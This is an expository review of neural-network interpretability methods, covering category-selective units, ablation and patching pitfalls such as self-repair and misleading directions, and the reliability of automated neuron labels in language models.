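Certain regions of the human brain respond mainly to faces, places, bodies or words, and some units in artificial networks are similarly selective. Recent work gives good evidence that networks can depend on such units, at least when researchers remove many of them together.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles images, sound and text and assigned its units positions on a flat sheet. They then trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond to similar things, as neighbouring cells in the brain do. To find face units, they used the same videos that neuroscientists use to find face regions in people. When they suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part of the model that were most selective for faces, the model identified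 almost no faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification nearly intact. When they instead raised the activations of 15% of the face units, the model reported a face for almost any input.

This evidence is much stronger than a correlation between activations and labels. Removing the units destroys the ability their name suggests but spares other abilities. Removing other selective units does not have the same effect, and activating the original units produces the predicted error. The result concerns a large group, though, and shows little about any one unit in it. The training also encouraged units to form clusters, although the researchers say that similar ablations are possible in models without this extra training. For example, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence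 and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied models that had learned from images without category labels. Removing the units selective for different categories produced different, specific failures of recognition.

In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) looked for category-selective units in 35 models and found them in every trained one. They report that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of human brain regions. If researchers leave out a model's face units and can still predict the activity of the human face region from the rest, then other units carry similar information. That doesn't tell us whether the model could still recognise a face without its face units, so the finding is compatible with the collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed.

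Dipani and Ratan Murty give a reason to be careful with names like "face unit". Across 515 images, the responses of the same brain region in different people typically correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the models' selective units and the brain. For example, the human face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the models' face units did not reproduce this.

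## What can removing or changing a unit hide?

Researchers who compare a unit's activity with the effect of removing it usually trust the removal more. Removal is better evidence of what the unit does, but it can also mislead. A unit can matter even if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and changing a unit can affect the output through a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

### Five interventions

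All the common interventions run the network on an input x, replace the unit's activation a(x) with another value, and let the later layers compute the output. They differ in which value they substitute.

| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the unit outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The average of a over a dataset | What happens if the unit stops varying with the input? |
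| Resampled ablation | a(x′), where x′ is a random input | What happens if the unit's activation is unrelated to the current input? |
| Interchange intervention | a(x′), where x′ differs from x in a chosen way | Does the output change as if the input had changed in that way? |
| Steering | a(x) + s | How does the output respond if the unit is more or less active? |

Many papers call an interchange intervention activation patching, or just patching. It also works on directions. If h(x) is the list of activations in a layer and v is a direction of length 1, patching from x′ into x along v gives

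h(x) + (v · h(x′) − v · h(x)) v

This sets the reading along v to its value on x′ and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Steering along v adds s · v to h(x).

A unit is necessary for an output if the network doesn't produce the output without the unit's normal activation. It is sufficient if setting the unit to some value produces the output while the rest of the network stays as it was. Ablation tests for necessity, and steering a unit upwards tests for sufficiency. An interchange intervention can test either. Running the network on a dog photo with the unit's activation from a car photo tests whether the unit is necessary for a high dog score, and running it on the car photo with the activation from the dog photo tests whether the unit is sufficient.

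The two dog detectors in the small dog network were each sufficient for a high score, but neither was necessary. The opposite is just as easy to build. Take an output

y = max(0, p + q − 1)

where p and q are units with activations of 0 or 1. If both are 1, then y is 1, and removing either unit makes it 0, so both are necessary. If both are 0, raising p to 1 leaves y at 0, so p is not sufficient. But if q is already 1, raising p is enough. Whether a unit is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on what the other units are doing, and a researcher who runs only one kind of test will miss one kind of unit.

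### When the rest of the network makes up for the loss

In a well-studied example, the early language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of 2.57 between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Removing all three heads changed the gap by only 0.28, because eight other heads, called backups, made up for the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

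Researchers call this self-repair and measure it by comparing two effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when all later parts of the network can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other part is held at its normal value. Language models of this kind add each component's output to a running total, and a final step uses that total to compute a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is therefore roughly its own contribution to the score. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

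In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made such measurements on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a group of heads) at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word but lowered it less after the ablation. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without randomly switching off parts of it, which had been suggested as the reason models learn self-repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may even be more robust to ablation.

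Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model predicted the next word better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no other unit taking over. Before computing its scores, the model applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so LayerNorm enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give the change in a word's score as

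change in score = (r − 1) · original score + r · (change in direct effect)

where r is the old size of the total divided by the new size. Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so an ablation that should have cost 0.5 costs 0.31. By a rough estimate, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Another part of the apparent repair comes from neurons that always offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 10 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. This looks like 7 points of repair, but the neuron has only stopped subtracting. As Rushing and Nanda point out, it isn't obvious whether the head's "true" effect is then 10 or 3.

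Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one they had on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured what later neurons and directions contributed at each step. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

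contribution = constant + γ · (strength of the core's signal)

Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they opposed the core in the unaltered model and opposed it less as the core's signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps left out of the fit.

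This is good evidence that a later unit can seem to take over without any change in what it does. We can't infer how common such units are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The straight lines also hold only within the normal range of the core's activations. Standing opposition may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from the model Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that suppress a word the model is about to repeat gradually stopped suppressing it. When the researchers instead blocked only the direct input from the retrieval heads, the suppressing heads still stopped suppressing the word, but the backup heads did not respond more strongly. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to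 a less direct effect of the removal.

Names like "backup head" therefore need the same caution as names like "dog neuron". The supposed backups were named for what they did in one experiment, but on more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names even when nothing had been removed.

The best control for redundancy is to remove units together. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, both with the three main heads in place and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the dog network, h3 would rank high once h1 was gone. For GPT-2, this method ranked a random known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the growth was not just a reaction to damage. Gong and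 colleagues also proved that no measurement of single units in the intact model can always distinguish a fully inactive backup from an irrelevant unit.

The method needs only two tests per candidate instead of a test of every combination, but researchers must already know which units to remove first. If they don't, they can rank units by some measure and remove more and more of them. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, did this in small image classifiers because removing one neuron at a time usually had a negligible effect. Selectivity did not predict importance when they ranked neurons across the whole network, much as Morcos and colleagues had found. But when they ranked neurons within one layer at a time, removing the more selective ones did more damage, at least in networks with ReLU units.

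### The replacement value, the measure and the average

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input, and the next layer adds this to its total. Mean ablation replaces the output with its mean, which is also 5, so nothing changes. Zero ablation lowers the total by 5 on every input and may ruin the network's performance. Both results are correct, because the network depends on the constant even though the unit carries no information about the input.

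Ahmad and colleagues put the different replacements on one scale. If a unit's activation is a on a true statement and a′ on the matching false one, replacing a with the value r leaves a signal of strength

λ = 2(m − r) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A strength of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4. Replacing 6 with 0 gives 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. Zero ablation therefore doesn't remove the signal but reverses it and doubles it. If the average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that the methods disagree about the unit, when they have only applied different amounts of the same change.

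Zero ablation can also disturb the rest of the model more than mean or resampled ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked at the words to which one head in a small language model contributed most. Removing the head made LayerNorm enlarge the remaining signals for 100% of these words with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampled ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's scale fixed. Resampling is noisier because the replacement depends on the input it comes from, and McGrath and colleagues found that a stable result requires a fairly large number of replacements.

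How researchers score the output matters as much as the replacement they choose. In the task with Mary and John, another study found an average gap of about 3.5 between the scores of the right and wrong names, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. An intervention that halves the gap to 1.75 still leaves the right name nearly 6 times as likely, so it can have a 50% effect on the gap without changing any of the model's answers. Measuring the gap is better for finding a unit that contributes to the behaviour alongside others, and counting changed answers is better for deciding whether a unit controls the behaviour, so it makes sense to report both.

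Averaging over inputs can also hide differences between them. Imagine that steering a unit raises the score of the desired answer by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average effect is +1.1, so the steering would appear to work on average. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports a real case with prompts about gun rights. The average rose smoothly as the steering got stronger, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the prompts. In a second case, a learned feature seemed important for the whole task with Mary and John, but it was involved only when the names appeared in one of the two possible orders.

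The average can also understate a unit's effect. If an ablation raises the score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is 0 although the unit affects every input. Plotting the effect on each input reveals both problems, and so does reporting the variation along with the mean. Dividing the inputs into groups helps explain the variation, but the researcher should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that seems to matter.

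### States that no input produces

Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a network into an internal state that no input would produce. The network was not trained on such off-distribution states, so we may learn little from its response about how it normally works.

An intervention doesn't have to be extreme to produce an off-distribution state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of two units whose activations for some class always lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first unit's activation from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at 1.41 from the centre, even though each activation is normal on its own. The researchers proved that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the units,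 patching enough examples will eventually produce such a state. They also found off-distribution states in three common methods applied to real language models.

Many of these states are harmless. If the next layer ignores the difference between the new state and a normal one, the later computation is the same. But the new state may also activate a unit that is silent on every normal input. Grant and colleagues show this in a small network with four inputs, p, q, r and s, and three ReLU units:

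u₁ = max(0, 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, q − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, p + q − r − s)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is above 0 and "B" otherwise. Two normal inputs give A and two give B. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A minus the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This is a standard way to choose a steering direction.

| Input (p, q, r, s) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
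|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works on both B inputs, but on the first it works only by activating u₃, which plays no part in recognising a normal A. Someone who saw only the output would think that steering had imitated the network's usual method. Averages are also risky here, because the average of the two A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units 0, so the network would classify it as a B.

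The researchers also extend this network to show that an off-distribution state can change the output in one context but not in another. Finding every such case would mean testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

A simple control is to record which later units are active after the intervention and check whether any of them is inactive on normal inputs. Another is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of normal states and check whether the effect survives, which it doesn't for the first B input. Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to normal states. This reduced the mismatch in a language model without making the interventions less accurate, and in small artificial tasks they transferred better to new classes. They concede that staying closer to normal states lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't rule them out.

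### When patching finds a direction that the network does not use

Patching along a direction can create a misleading effect even when the researcher has carefully matched two ordinary inputs. Suppose a layer has two units whose state is (c, 0), where c is 1 if the input shows concept A and −1 if it shows concept B. The output depends only on the second number, so it is 0 for both concepts.

We now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The reading along v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to B's state. This changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output now changes with the concept, and v seems to be the direction that represents it.

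| Patched from A into B | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| first number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They called the first number a disconnected direction, meaning that it varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. They called the second dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the variation in the first to change the second.

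A search for the most effective direction will find this mixture. For a direction (cos θ, sin θ), the patch changes the output by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ. This change is largest when θ is 45 degrees, where the two components have equal weight.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched among 3,072 neurons in layer 8 whose combined output is only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions they searched are disconnected. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the two names. Without the disconnected part of the direction, patching removed 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the layer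 widened the gap by 8%, so the layer as a whole did not seem to carry the order of the names.

By contrast, patching a direction in the running total after layer 8 removed 140.7% of the gap, so the model on average scored the other name higher. Patching removed 127.5% of the gap when the direction excluded the part that doesn't affect the relevant later heads, and 123.6% when the whole running total was patched. The contrast between the two directions is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the same search can find a direction the model uses and one that it probably doesn't.

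The researchers also found a misleading direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions result from the layer's position in the model rather than from what it has learned. They found more misleading directions in a larger model's recall of facts, where patching could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Some methods for editing a model's facts change its weights in a way nearly equivalent to such a patch. This could explain why these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

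Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions are facts about the geometry of the network, not illusions. They also argue that the test for detecting illusions can reject a genuine direction. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, whose state is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries x to the output, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), should pass. The test removes the part of that direction that is disconnected from the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5 along the original direction, but only 1.8 along what is left.

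The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and if we rescale the direction to that length, the patch gives 5 and the genuine direction passes the test. The misleading direction in this network, an equal mixture of the first two numbers, then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the three numbers and both directions have the same connected part. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in this toy network, but for a different reason from the one they give.

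Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. The direction in layer 8 removed 46.7% of the gap but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the job, so one that removes half the gap is significant, and three of them together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the experiment on facts was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others. This criticism seems fair, but it does not apply to the experiment with names, where the researchers tested the direction on new names and sentences.

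The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that patching the neurons of layer 8 changed about 4% of answers, while patching the running total changed 70%. The interpretation is ambiguous because the state (c, 0) is the sum of (c/2, c/2) and (c/2, −c/2). We could say that the network ignores c, or that it sends c to the output by two routes that cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues consider the second account unlikely because it would require such cancelling pairs in layer after layer, including layers with random weights.

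More recent work has moved towards treating the effect as a problem. Grant and colleagues count patching along dormant directions as a way of producing off-distribution states, and Christopher Potts co-wrote both that paper and the reply. Whether the effect is called an "illusion" matters less than what is being claimed. In the example with (c, 0), patching along v can control the output, but naming v after the concept would wrongly suggest that the output normally depends on that concept.

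The most useful controls are the ones in the table, which compare the direction with its parts and with the whole layer. If a direction works much better than the layer that contains it, the difference needs an explanation. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the running total, because every signal that goes from earlier layers to later ones at that position passes through it. They recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

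### Damage and function

Even when a unit is clearly necessary for an ability, that ability may be a poor description of what the unit does. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a chip whose design is fully known. They simulated the processor of an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because transistors carry out small steps of operations such as addition, and one game happened to need a step that the other two did not.

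The study shows that selective damage can't establish whether face units are misnamed, especially when researchers test only a few abilities. Testing more abilities would partly help, because a transistor that is necessary for one game out of three would probably turn out to be necessary for many other programs. The study doesn't show that face units are as misnamed as the Donkey Kong transistor, since a processor is designed to run any program, whereas training can give a network parts that serve one purpose.

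Damage to one part can also interfere with parts that have a different job. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches, birds that learn a song. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the song at once, which suggests that the bird needs the region to sing. But when researchers destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss of input from the region had disrupted other regions that depend on it, and these could work without that input once they had adjusted.

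Ablating a unit resembles the temporary silencing, because the weights stay the same and the later layers cannot adjust. Retraining the network after the ablation would be closer to the permanent damage, but it would show whether the network could learn to do without the unit rather than whether it uses the unit now. Mean or resampled ablation is a gentler control, because the later layers at least receive a value of the usual size.

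Combining several interventions can tell us more than any one of them. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, activity there quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Together, the two experiments show that each side can keep the plan and restore it in the other.

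Rival hypotheses about a part's role should also predict different results, as Hu and colleagues recommend. The hypothesis that the transistor is part of an adder predicts wrong sums in every program that uses that adder, including untested ones. The hypothesis that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor" predicts only that one game will fail, which the researchers already knew.

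## Can a written description of a unit be trusted?

A large language model has far too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models describe them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

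### How a model writes and scores a label

GPT-4 receives a few text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, split into tokens (words or parts of words), with the neuron's activation listed after each token. It then writes a short label, such as "years, specifically four-digit years". A second model, the simulator, receives the label and some excerpts without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so if the real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 4, a prediction of 0, 0, 2 and 1 scores 1.

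Half of the scoring excerpts are among those that activate the neuron most, and half are random. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which the researchers took to mean that the label accounts for most of what strongly activates the neuron. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar text, since they are "simply describing a correlation", and that they leave out the neuron's effects. A neuron that activates on full stops would get the same label whether it causes later layers to capitalise the next word or helps to count sentences.

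EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model writes the descriptions. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

At this scale nobody reads most of the labels. One label on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes them, is the labelling model's long, unedited reasoning about the word "fact". The texts that activate the unit include "fact-checking" and "factsheets", but also "factories" and the software package "factoextra". This suggests that the unit responds to the letters "fact" rather than to the idea of a fact, and the reasoning alternates between the two explanations. The labelling model also had a list of the words the unit promotes in the output, but did not use it, calling it "very noisy and multilingual".

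### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 labels chosen at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit the label and on no others. They then calculated

precision = strings that fit the label and activate the neuron / strings that fit the label

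recall = strings that fit the label and activate the neuron / strings that activate the neuron

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for examples that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

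The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, with a mean F1 of 0.56. So about a third of the strings that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The one for four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels did contain information. But a higher score was no sign of a better label, since the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. (All of these labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, which makes any relation harder to see.)

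The exact figures depend on what counts as active. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above 0 as active, so a very weak response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. A higher threshold would probably raise recall and lower precision.

They also depend on what a label means, which is often unclear. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not cover pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write labels in a programming language than in English. Such labels would be easier to test but harder for most people to read.

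### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an example to explain the gap between the scores and their own results. Suppose a label says "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron activates only on "2000". If half the test strings contain "2000" and the other half contain "2001", the label's precision is 0.5.

Now score the same label on five strong excerpts and five random ones. The strong excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake shows up only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the probability of that is

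1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. It would take about 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding the mistake, whereas a researcher who deliberately writes a sentence with "2001" in it finds it at once.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether this is a general problem. They started with labels that fit their units and made each one too broad, by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many, or too narrow, by removing half of the inputs it covered. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. With inputs sampled evenly from the whole dataset, correlation scored the altered label lower for more than 99% of units in both tests. When half of the inputs came from the unit's strongest examples, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, the score fell for 88% of units when the label became too narrow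 and for only 60% when it became too broad. The problem therefore comes from how the inputs are chosen, not from correlation itself. Only five of the 18 measures passed, including F1 and correlation with even sampling.

Random sampling can miss the text that activates a rarely active unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a learned feature that activates only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will often include neither, leaving no activating text to test the label on. Researchers can write test sentences instead, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests based only on generated inputs tend to favour labels that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided this by also searching real text for anything else that activated the neuron.

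### Do the labels find the neurons that matter?

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether neurons carry the information their label describes to the output. For example, while the model processes the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the researcher gives the chosen neurons the activations they had when the year in the prompt was 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Their tasks included converting units of measurement, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

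For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and intervened on the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to the whole layer. One ranking was random, and another used the GPT-4 labels and their scores. The third used token correlation, which ranked a neuron near the top if it was highly active on tokens for the concept and less active on other tokens in the test prompts.

Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and better only for numbers. Neurons chosen by token correlation did much better than both on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

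Correlation therefore has some value as evidence of what neurons do. Token correlation doesn't measure what happens after a neuron activates, yet it was a good guide to which neurons would change the answer. The labels are also based on activations, so most of the useful information must have been lost in turning those activations into a short phrase and a score. But we know that the correlated neurons matter only because the researchers then intervened on them.

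The comparison somewhat favours token correlation, which was calculated on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its labels without knowing the tasks. Some concepts also had few matching labels. Only 0.3% of the labels mention time expressions, so most neurons in even the top 1% would have had labels about something else. The results also concern large groups of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

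### Descriptions based on the output

If the aim is to describe what a unit does, one obvious remedy is to show the labelling model what the unit changes in the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. The cheaper one needs no input text. It calculates

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the vector that represents the unit in the layer, and U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for every token. The list w then shows which tokens the unit would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly. A language model writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest. The other method holds the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

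In one example, a feature activates on sentences about business and competition, but raising its activation makes the model write about war. Neither description is wrong, but together they suggest that the feature represents something more specific, such as trade wars and bidding wars.

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they raised the unit's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. A judge model picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

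Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels written from activating examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two kinds of output-based label. The output-based labels did better on the output test, for these neurons and for every other model and type of unit in the study, including learned features. A label that predicts well when a unit activates can therefore be poor at predicting what the unit does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several scores for how well a label predicts activation were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

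Labels that draw on both kinds of evidence usually did best, but labels for neurons still scored low on the output test. One combination of two methods reached only 41.7%, not far above guessing. The score may be low partly because of the test, which the researchers call fairly noisy, and partly because a single neuron has little effect on a whole passage.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 learned features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the other. The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation. For example, one feature had the labels "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events" and "concepts related to self-reflection, purpose, and generalization".

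Output-based labels can also help to find inputs that activate a unit. Some learned features are called "dead" because no text in the dataset activates them. Researchers built 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features, using the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses and the labels written from those tokens. In the model's running total (the residual stream), 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in its layers of neurons. Some of these successes may be due to chance because each feature was tested on so many prompts. Most also came from a single token placed after the marker that begins a text, which is unusual input. Still, a unit that looks inactive on one dataset may activate on other text.

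Output-based labels also have limits. Multiplying by U ignores everything the later layers do, and labels made this way did worse in early layers. Steering takes those layers into account, but it tests only whether the unit is sufficient for an effect, not whether it is necessary. Both methods also work only if a list of words can express the effect.

### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

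In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied automated description to language models with random weights, which produce no sensible text and so have no learned behaviour for a label to explain. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and had a language model describe 100 autoencoder features from each layer they studied.

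The main scoring method was fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulation. The scoring model is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens match the label. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions were similar in every layer tested. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random code every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

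The labels for the random networks could still be correct. For example, one feature in an untrained network activated on the word "papers" and was labeled accordingly. A random network keeps different words distinct to some extent because each word enters as its own list of numbers, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that picks out one word. Features of the random networks were mostly tied to one or a few tokens, while those of the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues show that the average score can be high even when the network does nothing useful with its features, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

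Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised part of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. Autoencoders with such restrictions scored 0.87 on automated description, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. A high score is therefore also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

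### High scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well a simple rule could do on these tests without the label. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where a feature was active and 3.6 in passages where it was not. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks, which the site does not store.) One rule used only the number of marks in a passage and the number that each test used for inactive passages. It was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. Another rule, which used only the marks in the test, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

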